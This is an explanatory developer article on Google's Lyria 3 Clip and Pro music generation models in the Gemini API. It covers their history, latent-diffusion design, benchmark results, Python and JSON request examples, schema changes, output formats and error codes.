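# Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro for developers: Google's March 2026 release through the Gemini API

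## What Google released on 25 March 2026

Lyria 3 is Google's family of music generation models. A user describes a piece of music in words, or adds a picture, and the model returns a finished recording, with singing if the user wants it. On 25 March 2026, Google released two Lyria 3 models to software developers: Lyria 3 Clip, which makes 30-second clips, and Lyria 3 Pro, which makes songs of up to about three minutes. Google's current developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, recommends a successor, Lyria 3.5, instead of Pro for full songs.

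### Two models behind an API

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another in a fixed format. The Gemini API is Google's API for its AI models. To use it, a developer gets an API key from Google, a string of characters that works like a password and ties each request to an account. For example, an app for editing holiday videos could send Google the key and a line of text such as "gentle ukulele, no vocals". A model on Google's servers would generate the music, and Google would send back an audio file for the app to add to the video. The app's users need not know that Google supplied the music.

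Google offers many models through the same API, so developers have to specify a model ID in every request. Clip's ID is `lyria-3-clip-preview` and Pro's is `lyria-3-pro-preview`.

Clip always returns 30 seconds of music. Google's developer announcement, *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*, presents it as the fast model for large numbers of requests and recommends it for prototypes, background loops and social media. Pro is for whole songs, with verses, choruses and bridges.

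Google's announcement gives the length of a Pro song as "up to approximately three minutes". The *Vertex AI release notes*, which cover Google's platform for business customers, give it as 184 seconds (three minutes and four seconds). *Generate music with Lyria 3*, the developer guide as it stood in June 2026, gives it as "a couple of minutes" and adds that developers can influence the length, for example by asking for a two-minute song. These descriptions are compatible if 184 seconds is the maximum, which it probably is. In the guide, Google also advises developers to test their prompts on Clip, the faster model, before generating a full song with Pro.

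Both model IDs end in "preview" because the models are in public preview: anyone may use them, but Google has not yet committed itself to a stable version and may change or withdraw them. The terms on Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* page still allow business customers to use the models in production and for commercial purposes, and to pass the music on to third parties. However, developers may get little notice of a shutdown. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in its Gemini API changelog that it would shut down the preview of a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 9 March, eleven days later. The old ID then led to a newer preview instead of failing.

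### Three ways in

Developers could reach both models in three places from the first day: the Gemini API, Google AI Studio and Vertex AI.

AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models and manage their API keys. According to *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025), Google intends developers to test ideas and build quick prototypes in AI Studio, then use the API to build at scale. For Lyria 3, Google added a music page to AI Studio, where a developer picks one of the two models from a menu, types a description or lays the song out section by section, and listens to the result without writing any code. The page requires a paid API key.

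Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for businesses, which Google's documentation from mid-2026 calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The model IDs are the same there, but Google's pitch is different. Google's companion post of 25 March, *Lyria 3 Pro*, is aimed at businesses that need large amounts of audio on demand, such as game soundtracks.

Both Clip and Pro were available on Vertex AI from 25 March, although that companion post mentions only Pro in connection with the platform. Google Cloud's release notes list both models under that date, and the model page gives the same release date for both. *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) presented them to Google Cloud's customers as news on 7 April, thirteen days after those customers had gained access. Where the posts and the dated release notes differ, the notes are the better guide to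 what was available and when.

### What the name "Lyria 3" covers

Google uses "Lyria 3" both for the whole model family and for the 30-second model alone. The developer guide uses it for the family, which consists of Clip and Pro. The AI Studio menu listed "Lyria 3 (30s)", the model called Lyria 3 Clip in the API, next to "Lyria 3 Pro (Full Song)". Gupta and Miyara use both senses within a few lines, introducing Lyria 3 as a family of models and then listing its members as Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3. Google Cloud's *Lyria* page, an overview for Vertex AI users, uses "Lyria 3" for the 30-second clips and "Lyria 3 Pro" for the 184-second tracks.

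The double use of the name probably dates from February 2026, when Google first offered Lyria 3 to the public. The product then made only 30-second tracks, and there was no Pro model to distinguish it from. The statement that Lyria 3 makes 30-second tracks is true of only one model in the family. The model IDs are the safe way to tell what a page is about, since Google uses the same two on both platforms and neither is plain `lyria-3`.

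### What developers had before

Developers already had access to two older Lyria models with quite different uses. Lyria 2 reached general availability, the stable stage after preview, on Vertex AI on 20 May 2025. Google released Lyria RealTime in the Gemini API as an experimental model the same day.

According to Google Cloud's *Lyria API* page, a developer using Lyria 2 sends a description in US English and gets back a 30-second clip of instrumental music in a single request. The request can also include a second description of what to leave out, such as drums, and a seed, which is a number meant to reproduce the same audio when the rest of the request is the same.

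Lyria RealTime streams music continuously instead of returning a finished clip. The program keeps a connection to Google open, and music arrives in small chunks for as long as the session plays. The developer, or the person using her app, can change the music as it plays. Google's *Real-time music generation using Lyria RealTime* explains that a program can send several text prompts at once, each with a weight, so that "piano" counts for more than "meditation". It can also change settings such as tempo (between 60 and 200 beats per minute) or how densely the notes fall. Basu Mallick and colleagues suggested using RealTime for a soundtrack that responds to what happens in an app, or for a new kind of musical instrument. RealTime is also instrumental, though one setting adds voices as another instrument, without words.

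So neither model could produce a song with lyrics or a composed piece longer than half a minute. RealTime could play for longer, but only as a stream that someone steered, without a plan of verses and choruses. Until 25 March it was also the only Lyria model on the Gemini API, so developers there, unlike Google Cloud's customers, had no Lyria model that would return a finished piece of music.

| Model | Model ID | Where developers found it | What it returns | Voices | Input |
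|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 2 | `lyria-002` | Vertex AI | 30-second clip | None | Text in US English |
| Lyria RealTime | `lyria-realtime-exp` | Gemini API, AI Studio | Continuous stream | Vocal sounds as an instrument | Weighted text prompts and settings |
| Lyria 3 Clip | `lyria-3-clip-preview` | Gemini API, AI Studio, Vertex AI | 30-second clip | Singing with lyrics | Text and images |
| Lyria 3 Pro | `lyria-3-pro-preview` | Gemini API, AI Studio, Vertex AI | Song of up to about three minutes | Singing with lyrics | Text and images |

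The largest change from Lyria 2 is singing. Both Lyria 3 models can produce vocals, and they can write the lyrics or use words that the developer supplies. The lyrics are in the language of the prompt, whereas Lyria 2 took prompts only in US English. Developers can also now attach up to ten images to a request, which the model uses to guide the mood and style of the music. Song structure is mainly a feature of Pro, because Clip's 30 seconds leave little room for it. Clip's output is no longer than Lyria 2's, so a business that already used Lyria 2 for short instrumental loops had less reason to switch than one that wanted a jingle with words.

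Lyria 3 did not keep all the strengths of the older models. Google warns in the Lyria 3 guide that the same prompt may give different results each time, and the guide lists no equivalent to Lyria 2's seed. A developer also cannot send a clip back and ask for the same tune with a quieter bass, because each request is independent. RealTime remained the model to use for music that changes while it plays, and Google kept it in AI Studio next to Pro.

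### From the Gemini app to the API

The public had Lyria 3 before developers did. On 18 February, Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) announced in *A new way to express yourself* that the model was coming to the Gemini app, Google's consumer AI assistant, as a beta. Users aged 18 and over could describe a song in any of eight languages, or upload a photo or video, and receive a 30-second track with lyrics and cover art. The same post announced Lyria 3 for Dream Track, a YouTube tool that makes soundtracks for short videos. Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that the "goal of these tracks isn't to create a musical masterpiece" and offered them as a fun way for people to express themselves. Five weeks later, Google was promoting Pro to developers as the standard for "studio-quality, premium output".

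When Lyria 3 launched in February, people could request music in the app, but developers had no API to request it from their own programs. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, covered the launch that day and described an API as a possibility "down the road". Google released one on 25 March, nineteen days after musicians sued the company over the music it used to train its models.

Users of the Gemini app could give it a video, but the two models in the API take only text and images, so a developer who wants music to match a video has to have something else turn the footage into a description or stills first. Developers got 30-second tracks five weeks after the public did in February. Lyria 3 Pro, which makes longer songs, was new to everyone on 25 March, and Google Workspace's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) announced the longer songs to the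 app's users that same day. Google also began adding Pro to the Gemini app for paying subscribers, to the video editor Google Vids, and to ProducerAI, a music-making tool for artists, producers and songwriters.

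## How the model turns a prompt into a song, and how well it does

Google has described the main stages of the process but few details. A hidden component first rewrites the user's prompt. The system then plans the song's structure and generates the music in compressed form, using a method called latent diffusion. Finally, a decoder expands the result into stereo sound, and Google returns the recording with the lyrics as text.

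### Rewriting the prompt and planning the song

A prompt such as "a sea shanty about a bus that never comes" doesn't specify a tempo, instruments or number of verses, so the system has to choose them. According to Google's Lyria 3 guide, an internal "prompt rewriter" interprets instructions written in ordinary language. For the shanty, it might add an accordion, a stomping beat and a chorus for several voices, but this is a guess because Google does not show developers the rewritten prompt.

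Rewriting the prompt makes bad results harder to diagnose. If a developer asks for D minor and gets C major, she cannot tell whether the rewriter dropped the instruction or the music model failed to follow it.

The system also plans the song's sections, such as the intro, verses and chorus, before it generates any audio. Developers can see some of this plan because the response includes text blocks alongside the audio, with the lyrics or a JSON description of the song's structure. When Google launched Pro, it claimed that the model "better understands musical composition", but gave no measurements.

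Google has not said what writes the lyrics. The diffusion stage produces audio, so a language model probably writes them, and perhaps the same model rewrites the prompt.

### Why the model works on compressed audio

Digital audio is a long list of numbers called samples, each of which records the level of the sound wave at one instant. Lyria 3 produces 44.1 kHz stereo, which means 44,100 samples per second for each of two channels. A three-minute song therefore contains

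$$180 \times 44{,}100 \times 2 = 15{,}876{,}000$$

or about 15.9 million samples. Even a 30-second clip contains 2.6 million.

A diffusion model typically processes the whole piece many times, so working on raw samples would require a lot of computation. The computation can also grow faster than the length of the song, because in a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, every position in a sequence interacts with every other. Three minutes of audio is sampled at 7.9 million instants, which would give about 63 trillion pairs.

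Much of this detail is redundant. A held note repeats nearly the same wave hundreds of times a second, and a neural network called an encoder can learn to store it in far fewer numbers, called latents. In its model card for Lyria 3, a short document on the model's design, testing and limits, Google describes the architecture as latent diffusion "applied to temporal audio latents". "Temporal" probably means the latents run in time order, so each stretch of them corresponds to a stretch of the song.

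Google has not published Lyria 3's compression ratio, but *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, 2025) describes two other Google models that use SpectroStream, a tool for compressing and restoring audio. SpectroStream divides sound into 25 frames per second, each holding a small set of numbers. At that rate, three minutes of audio would take 4,500 frames, or about 20 million pairs of frames instead of 63 trillion pairs of raw audio samples.

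### How latent diffusion works

The formulas below are the standard ones for latent diffusion in general. Google has not published Lyria 3's own equations, which may differ.

In training, the encoder $E$ first turns a recording $x$ into latents, $z_0 = E(x)$. The training program then mixes in random noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

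Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ is the noise level. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (pure music) to almost 0 (pure noise) as $t$ rises. For example, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the formula multiplies the music by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. If one latent has the value 1.5 and its noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latents, the noise level and a description $c$ of the music, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to make its average squared error as small as possible:

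$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

In the example, the right answer is −0.5. A network that finds it can recover the original value exactly: (0.9 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.5. The description gives the network a clue about what lies under the noise. Google trained Lyria 3 on audio with text captions at different levels of detail, and a network trained this way learns which sounds go with a word like "accordion".

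To generate a new song, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much noise belongs to step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to that step. The last term adds a small amount of fresh noise $\eta$, except at the final step. The process needs many steps because the network's early predictions are poor, when the latents are almost all noise and could have come from many different songs. At the end, a decoder $D$ turns the clean latents into sound, $\hat{x} = D(z_0)$.

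The random starting point helps explain why the same prompt can give a different song each time. A seed, like the one Lyria 2 accepts, normally fixes the random numbers.

According to the model card, Google trained Lyria 3 further after this first phase, using supervised fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or an automatic critic rate highly. Google lists both as safety measures, though developers of such models also commonly use them to improve quality.

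### How images enter

The model card lists text as the only input, but the API also accepts images. Both can be right if another model describes each image in words before Lyria 3 starts. According to *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the Gemini app converts images and videos to text and passes the text to Lyria 3.

Google has not confirmed that the API works the same way. The developer guide describes music "inspired by the visual content" but doesn't explain how the model gets that content. One of Google's demos for the March launch uses a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to turn a video into a prompt for Lyria, but that happens before the request reaches the music model. Google's *Lyria 3.5*, the developer page for the successor, lists both text and images as inputs without explaining what happens to them after a developer sends them.

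The most likely explanation is still that the photo is converted to a text description. When Google updated the model card in March 2026, the month it opened the API, it kept text as the only input. If the photo is converted, anything the description leaves out cannot affect the music. A developer who wants to know exactly what Lyria 3 receives can have another model describe the photo, then edit the description and send it instead of the photo.

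### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not published the model's size, the recordings it trained on, or the number of denoising steps. It also has not said what type of neural network does the denoising, whether the system generates a full song in one piece or in sections, or whether Clip and Pro are the same network run for different lengths. The model card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions" and has no separate entries for Clip and Pro.

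The Batch calls Lyria 3 a latent diffusion model and also lists its architecture as undisclosed. Both descriptions are fair, because latent diffusion is a general method that doesn't specify most of a model's design.

### Magenta RealTime is a different kind of model

In June 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reported that Google had told a court that Magenta RealTime, a music model anyone can download and inspect, shares Lyria's architecture. If Lyria 3 shares that design, outsiders could learn much more about it by studying Magenta RealTime. The musicians suing Google allege that it extracted "voiceprints" from their recordings, and Google's lawyers pointed out that nobody had found any in Magenta RealTime.

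In Google's memorandum of 8 June 2026, the remark about shared architecture appears in a summary of the musicians' allegations. Google later quotes their complaint as calling Magenta RealTime an "open-weights cousin" of Lyria RealTime, the streaming model, which is a separate model from Lyria 3.

That narrower claim is correct. The Lyria Team writes in *Live Music Models* that Magenta RealTime and Lyria RealTime use the same core framework. Both work more like a language model than like the diffusion process described above. SpectroStream turns sound into tokens, entries from a fixed list like the words in a dictionary. A transformer then predicts the next tokens from the previous ones. Magenta RealTime generates music in two-second chunks, each based on the last ten seconds of music and the user's current prompt.

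This design suits live music because the model can begin playing before anyone has decided how the piece will end. But Lyria RealTime never revises tokens once it has committed to them, according to *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a rival real-time system. A diffusion model, by contrast, can adjust every part of the passage it is working on at each step, so the opening can still change to fit what follows.

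According to Google's model card, Lyria 3 is a diffusion model, so on the published evidence it does not share Magenta RealTime's architecture. Both models use compressed audio and guidance from text, and they may share parts that Google has not described. But the absence of voiceprints in Magenta RealTime is poor evidence about whether Lyria 3 has them.

The difference in method does not show which model makes better music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns against crediting reported quality to the type of model alone, because the training data and the evaluation also affect it.

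### Google's own evaluation

According to the model card, Google tested Lyria 3 with human and automated evaluations. It worked with music experts to write a wide range of prompts that checked whether the model could represent genres, moods and instruments. Some prompts covered concepts unlike those in the training data. Google compared the results with those of several other models, including Lyria 2, on musical quality, vocal quality, audio fidelity and how well the music followed the prompt.

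Google reports that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity, meaning the clarity and technical quality of the sound. It also reports that Lyria 3 follows prompts better "with lyrics", but Lyria 2 cannot sing lyrics, so it is unclear what Google compared.

The card contains no scores and omits the number of prompts and listeners, the names of the other companies' models, and whether Google tested Clip or Pro. It also has no results for musical or vocal quality, although Google lists both among the things it measured. A developer can conclude from it only that Google found Lyria 3 better than its previous model in some respects.

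Part of the difficulty is that listeners' reactions to music are hard to break down into separate scores. In *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of the podcast Google AI: Release Notes, three members of the DeepMind team discussed the importance of "vibe" in human evaluations.

### An automated test of instrumental clips

In September 2026, independent researchers Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues compared thirteen music generators, including Lyria 2 and Lyria 3, in *TTM-Bench*. They do not give a model ID for Lyria 3, but the 30-second tracks and low cost of four cents each suggest that they used Clip.

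The researchers started with 100 commercially released songs and extracted a description of each, including its genre, tempo and timbre. A language model turned the descriptions into prompts suited to each generator. Each generator then produced 2,000 tracks, and software compared them with the original songs and the prompts. The researchers removed the vocals from all the recordings, so the test covers only instrumental music.

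Each track received three scores. Semantic alignment measures how well the sound matches the prompt, using CLAP, a model that maps text and audio into a shared space. Genre alignment compares the genres that automatic classifiers detect in the new track and the original. Descriptor alignment compares timbre and tempo. The overall score weights these at 40%, 35% and 25%, respectively.

| Generator | Semantic | Genre | Descriptors | Overall |
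|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 0.476 | 0.676 | 0.829 | 0.634 |
| Lyria 3 | 0.460 | 0.665 | 0.868 | 0.634 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.834 | 0.631 |
| Lyria 2 | 0.380 | 0.647 | 0.827 | 0.585 |
| MusicGen Large (best open model) | 0.288 | 0.645 | 0.802 | 0.541 |

Lyria 3 ties with Stable Audio 2.5 for first place, and its small lead over Stable Audio 3 could easily come from the choice of songs. It improved most over Lyria 2 on semantic alignment, where the score rose from 0.380 to 0.460. This supports Google's claim that Lyria 3 follows prompts better, and extends that claim to music without lyrics.

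A track can match its prompt perfectly and still be dull. Adorni and colleagues present the overall score as a measure of how well a track matches its prompt, not of its general quality, and say they still need to check the score's weights against human judgments. CLAP may also favour some systems. The Lyria Team suggested in 2025 that an earlier model, Stable Audio Open, may have scored well on a CLAP test because its makers had used CLAP in training. If the same is true of the newer Stable Audio models, Lyria 3's small deficit on semantic alignment is only weak evidence that it follows prompts less closely.

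### What listeners prefer

The best evidence on Pro comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It plays listeners two tracks that different models made from the same prompt, hides the models' names, and asks which track they prefer. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company keeps the comparison fair by bringing the tracks to similar loudness, since people may otherwise favour the louder one, and converting them to the same file format. It asks for songs of about three minutes where a model allows that. For songs with vocals, each model has to write its own lyrics.

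From the votes, the company calculates a rating for each model on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a listener prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The table below gives Artificial Analysis' ratings for songs with vocals, from *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, as of 3 November 2026. Only votes from the company's own vetted listeners count. The last column applies the formula, assuming the company uses the usual scale.

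| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Chance that a listener prefers it to Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 63% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 62% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 58% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 52% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 50% |
| **Lyria 3 Pro** | **1048** | **1030–1066** | – |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 45% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | fixed | 43% |

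Pro ranks sixth of the thirteen models on the full list, based on 3,158 comparisons. It is clearly behind Suno's latest models and Mureka V9.5, and roughly level with Mureka V9. A listener would still prefer Pro's song to one from Suno v6, the leader, more than a third of the time.

For instrumental music, the available ratings are older. On 23 September 2026, Pro ranked sixth of sixteen on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, with 1102 points. Mureka V9 led with 1177, followed by Suno V5.5 with 1171. Lyria 2 had 1000, which implies that listeners would choose Pro over it about 64% of the time. These ratings came from public votes, and Artificial Analysis changed its statistical method in October. The two lists also use different reference models, so Pro's higher number here does not mean it is better at instrumentals than at songs.

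Neither list includes Clip. The lists also don't thoroughly test Pro's main selling point, the full-length song. Although the tracks are three minutes long, listeners can vote after hearing only ten seconds of each, which is too short to judge whether the last chorus follows well from the second verse. User-submitted prompts are limited to 200 characters, which leaves little room for the detailed instructions that developers can give Pro.

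### Pro and its successor

Google first released Lyria 3.5 on 29 July 2026 in Flow Music, its song-making platform. Google promised more natural music, more expressive vocals and better pronunciation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*. It published no new benchmark scores at launch, Li Dan (2026) noted in *谷歌AI音乐再升级* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The model reached the Gemini API on 4 September, McNeal (2026) reported in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5* now calls it the company's most advanced music model.

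So far, listener votes do not show that Lyria 3.5 improves on Pro. For songs with vocals, it leads by three points, far less than the margin of error. On the September instrumental list, it trailed by 17 points (1085 to 1102), though the intervals overlapped slightly. Lyria 3.5 may still be better at things these votes do not measure separately, such as pronunciation or keeping to a requested tempo. But if a developer switches from Pro to Lyria 3.5, listeners probably won't notice a large difference in the music.

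## What happens in an API call

To use either Lyria 3 Pro or Lyria 3.5, a program sends Google an API key, a model ID and a prompt, then waits while Google generates the music. The lyrics and the recording come back in one response. Both models accept the same kind of request, so a developer switching from Pro to 3.5 mainly has to change the model ID.

### Sending the request

Suppose the maker of a holiday video app wants a song for each video. The app should contact her own server, which holds her API key and sends the request to Google. If the key were in the app, users could extract it. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* warns developers never to put keys in code that runs on users' devices, and Google blocks keys it knows have leaked.

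This Python program for the server follows the sample in Google's Lyria 3 guide:

```python
from google import genai
import base64

gemini = genai.Client()
prompt = "A cheerful ukulele song about a day at the beach"
song = gemini.interactions.create(model="lyria-3-clip-preview", input=prompt)
if song.output_audio:
    music = base64.b64decode(song.output_audio.data)
    with open("beach.mp3", "wb") as file:
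        file.write(music)
print(song.output_text)
```

- `from google import genai` loads Google's own library for the API. This program needs version 2.0.0 or later.
- `import base64` loads Python's tool for decoding base64, the text format in which the music arrives.
- `gemini = genai.Client()` prepares the connection. The library reads the key from `GEMINI_API_KEY`, a setting on the server that is separate from the code.
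- `prompt =` stores the description of the song.
- `song = gemini.interactions.create(...)` sends the prompt to Clip and waits for the response.
- `if song.output_audio:` makes sure that there is some music before the program tries to save it.
- `music = base64.b64decode(...)` turns the base64 text back into an MP3.
- `with open("beach.mp3", "wb") as file:` creates an empty file. The letters `wb` mean that the program will write raw bytes to it, not text.
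- `file.write(music)` saves the MP3 in that file.
- `print(song.output_text)` displays the lyrics or the description of the song's structure.

To add holiday photos, the developer replaces the prompt with a list of the text and up to ten images, each labelled with its file type. She can include each photo in the request as base64. Google's *Genera música con Lyria 3*, a Spanish version of the guide, shows how she can instead upload it through Google's Files API and send only its address. Uploading makes sense if she expects to try several prompts with the same photos.

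The app then waits for the whole track. One third-party guide estimates a wait of about 30 seconds for Clip and a minute for Pro, so the app should show that the track is being generated and let the user keep editing.

### Reading the response

The response is in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "int_123",
  "steps": [{
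    "type": "model_output",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "[Verse 1] Sand between our toes..."},
      {"type": "audio", "data": "SUQzBAAAAAAA..."}
    ]
  }]
}
```

JSON can hold only text, so it carries an MP3 as Base64, which writes every three bytes of the file as four ordinary characters and makes the data a third larger.

The shortcut `output_audio` returns only the last block of audio in the response. For complex responses, Google recommends going through `steps` and reading each block. The text in the response may be lyrics or a JSON description of the song, so an app that displays it without checking could show users raw JSON.

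Google stores these interactions by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, according to Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Interactions API Skill*, a copy of instructions that Google wrote for coding agents. A program can use the `id` to fetch a stored interaction and its original prompt. That should let the program recover a song after a crash, though Google's Lyria guide does not mention this use. A developer whose users send private photos may prefer to turn storage off by setting `store` to false.

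### generateContent and the Interactions API

The sample above uses the Interactions API, the newer of the two request formats that work with Lyria 3. Most samples in Google's launch guide used the older one, generateContent.

| | generateContent | Interactions API |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID | In the web address | In the `model` field |
| Prompt and images | `contents`, divided into `parts` | `input` |
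| Where the result is | `candidates`, then `content`, then `parts` | `steps`, then `content` |
| Music | A part with `inline_data` | A block of type `audio` |
| Lyrics or structure | A part with `text` | A block of type `text` |
| Schema change of May and June 2026 | No effect | `outputs` became `steps` |

The two formats reach the same models, but their code is not interchangeable. In Python, for example, Google's library decodes the music automatically for generateContent but leaves it in base64 for the Interactions API. A developer who switches to the Interactions API without decoding the music will save a file that no music player can open.

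At launch, developers using `generateContent` had to request both `AUDIO` and `TEXT` output to get the lyrics. In Google's current guide, the basic request doesn't specify output types, and the response always includes the text.

Google has since made the Interactions API its default. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that generateContent still works but will not get new features for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. This matters little for Lyria, which uses no tools and treats each request separately. The Interactions API is probably the better choice for new projects, since Google favours it in its documentation, but developers with a working generateContent program have little reason to rewrite it.

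### The change from `outputs` to `steps`

The Interactions API was still in beta in March, and Google's music samples for it were out of date within eleven weeks. The samples read the music from a list named `outputs`. On 6 May, Google announced that it would replace this list with `steps`. According to Google's guide to the change, *Interactions API* (2026), the new structure prepares for features such as steering a model mid-task. Developers using Lyria had to update their programs even though they had no use for such features.

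| Date in 2026 | Programs that use Google's library | Programs that send web requests directly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Version 2.0.0 uses only `steps`; 1.x still uses `outputs` | `outputs` by default, `steps` on request |
| 26 May | No further change | `steps` by default, `outputs` on request |
| 8 June | Version 1.x stops working with the Interactions API | `steps` only |

Developers therefore had 33 days between the announcement and the final removal, but some programs could have failed much sooner. A server that installed the newest library automatically could have failed as early as 7 May. A program that sent web requests directly could have failed on 26 May unless it included a header specifying the old format.

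This kind of failure is confusing because Google may generate the song correctly while the program looks for it in the wrong place. The launch samples also used the `response_modalities` setting, which Google replaced with `response_format` at the same time, so developers had to check both the request and the code that read the response.

Programs that used generateContent needed no changes. Google says so explicitly in Google's *2.0.0* (2026), the release note for the new library.

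### What Lyria 3 does not support

Google's model pages list an input limit of 131,072 tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 English words, about the length of a novel. The lyrics of a three-minute song are a few hundred words, so developers are unlikely to reach the limit.

Google's *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* page (2026) lists the wrong model code, `lyria-3-clip-preview`, which is Clip's ID. Developers who copy it will get 30-second clips instead of full songs. The correct ID, `lyria-3-pro-preview`, appears in the page's heading and list of versions.

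That page and Google's *Lyria 3 Clip Preview* (2026) list the same unsupported features. The most important ones for an application are these:

| Unsupported feature | What it does with other models | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|
| Batch API | Processes a large set of requests in the background | To make 1,000 clips overnight, a program must send 1,000 requests and keep track of them itself |
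| Caching | Reuses a long piece of input across requests | The program sends its full instructions every time, which costs little because music prompts are short |
| Function calling | Lets the model ask the program for information or actions | The program must find out the length of a video, for example, before it writes the prompt |
| Structured output | Makes the model's text follow a format that the developer chose | The program cannot rely on the song description having particular fields |
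| Live API | Keeps a connection open for a two-way exchange | Users cannot change the music while it plays; Lyria RealTime is the model for that |

Lyria 3 also cannot search the web or open links. If a user wants a song about last night's football match, the program has to put the score in the prompt. The API does not produce the cover art that comes with songs in the Gemini app, so developers who want it need a separate image model.

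A second model can easily fill some of these gaps. A Gemini model that supports function calling could look up the football score, write the prompt and return a function call that the developer's program uses to call Lyria. This adds another request and another point of failure.

### MP3, WAV and file sizes

Both models return MP3 files by default. MP3 makes audio much smaller by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. Pro can also return WAV, which normally stores every sample in full. WAV is the better choice for editing or mixing the song afterwards, because each new save as an MP3 discards a little more detail.

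Google does not give the bit depth of its WAV files. At 16 bits (two bytes) per sample, the standard for CDs, the 15,876,000 samples in a three-minute song would take up about 31.8 MB. Base64 increases this by a third, to about 42.3 MB. Google does not give the bit rate of its MP3s either, but at a common rate of 192 kilobits per second, the same song would take up about 4.3 MB, or 5.8 MB in base64.

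The difference matters most on a busy server. While a program decodes a WAV, it may hold both the base64 text and the decoded audio in memory, about 74 MB in total. Decoding twenty songs at once would need almost 1.5 GB. Developers can reduce memory use by saving each decoded file immediately and discarding the base64 text.

Google's instructions for requesting WAV are confusing. With generateContent, the developer sets the audio type to `AUDIO_WAV`, although Google's current example uses Lyria 3.5 instead of Pro. For the Interactions API, Google's guide recommends `response_format`, but the sample contains only `{"type": "audio"}`, which doesn't specify WAV. The Spanish guide uses `response_mime_type="audio/wav"`, which Google removed in the schema change.

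In the new schema, developers specify the file type inside `response_format`, so the setting for WAV output is probably `{"type": "audio", "mime_type": "audio/wav"}`. A WAV file normally begins with the letters `RIFF`, so a program can confirm the format by checking for them before it chooses a file name.

### 48 kHz or 44.1 kHz?

When Google launched Lyria 3 in March, its changelog and developer guide listed 48 kHz audio. By June, the guide listed 44.1 kHz. The pages for Clip and Pro, last updated in March, still list 48 kHz.

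Google's changelog records no change in the sample rate. The model IDs stayed the same, so the launch figure was probably a mistake that Google later corrected in the guide. Google may instead have changed the output of the preview models without announcing it.

Listeners would not hear the difference between 44.1 kHz and 48 kHz audio, because 44.1 kHz audio can reproduce frequencies up to 22.05 kHz and human hearing stops at about 20 kHz. But a program that treats a 44.1 kHz recording as 48 kHz will play it almost 9% too fast and about one and a half semitones too high. This could easily happen in a video app, because video normally uses 48 kHz sound. A program can avoid the error by reading the rate from the file and converting the audio if necessary.

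### When a call fails

A failed call returns an error code, and the two request formats use different codes for the same problem. The table below lists the main codes from Google's *API errors* and its generateContent version.

| Problem | Interactions API | generateContent | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty request | `invalid_request` (400) | `INVALID_ARGUMENT` (400) | Correct the request |
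| Invalid key | `authentication` (401) | `INVALID_ARGUMENT` (400) | Check or replace the key |
| No permission | `permission_denied` (403) | `PERMISSION_DENIED` (403) | Check the key and the project's billing |
| Unknown or withdrawn model | `model_not_found` (404) | `NOT_FOUND` (404) | Correct the ID or use another model |
| Too many requests | `rate_limit_exceeded` (429) | `RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED` (429) | Wait, then retry |
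| Fault at Google | `api_error` (500) | `INTERNAL` (500) | Retry a few times |
| Service overloaded | `service_unavailable` (503) | `UNAVAILABLE` (503) | Wait, then retry |
| Request timed out | `deadline_exceeded` (504) | `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED` (504) | Allow more time |

Google's safety filters can also block a request, for example one for a particular artist's voice. The Interactions API then returns a code such as `safety`, `prohibited_content` or `recitation` (for copyright). Sending the same prompt again is unlikely to help, so the app should ask the user to change it.

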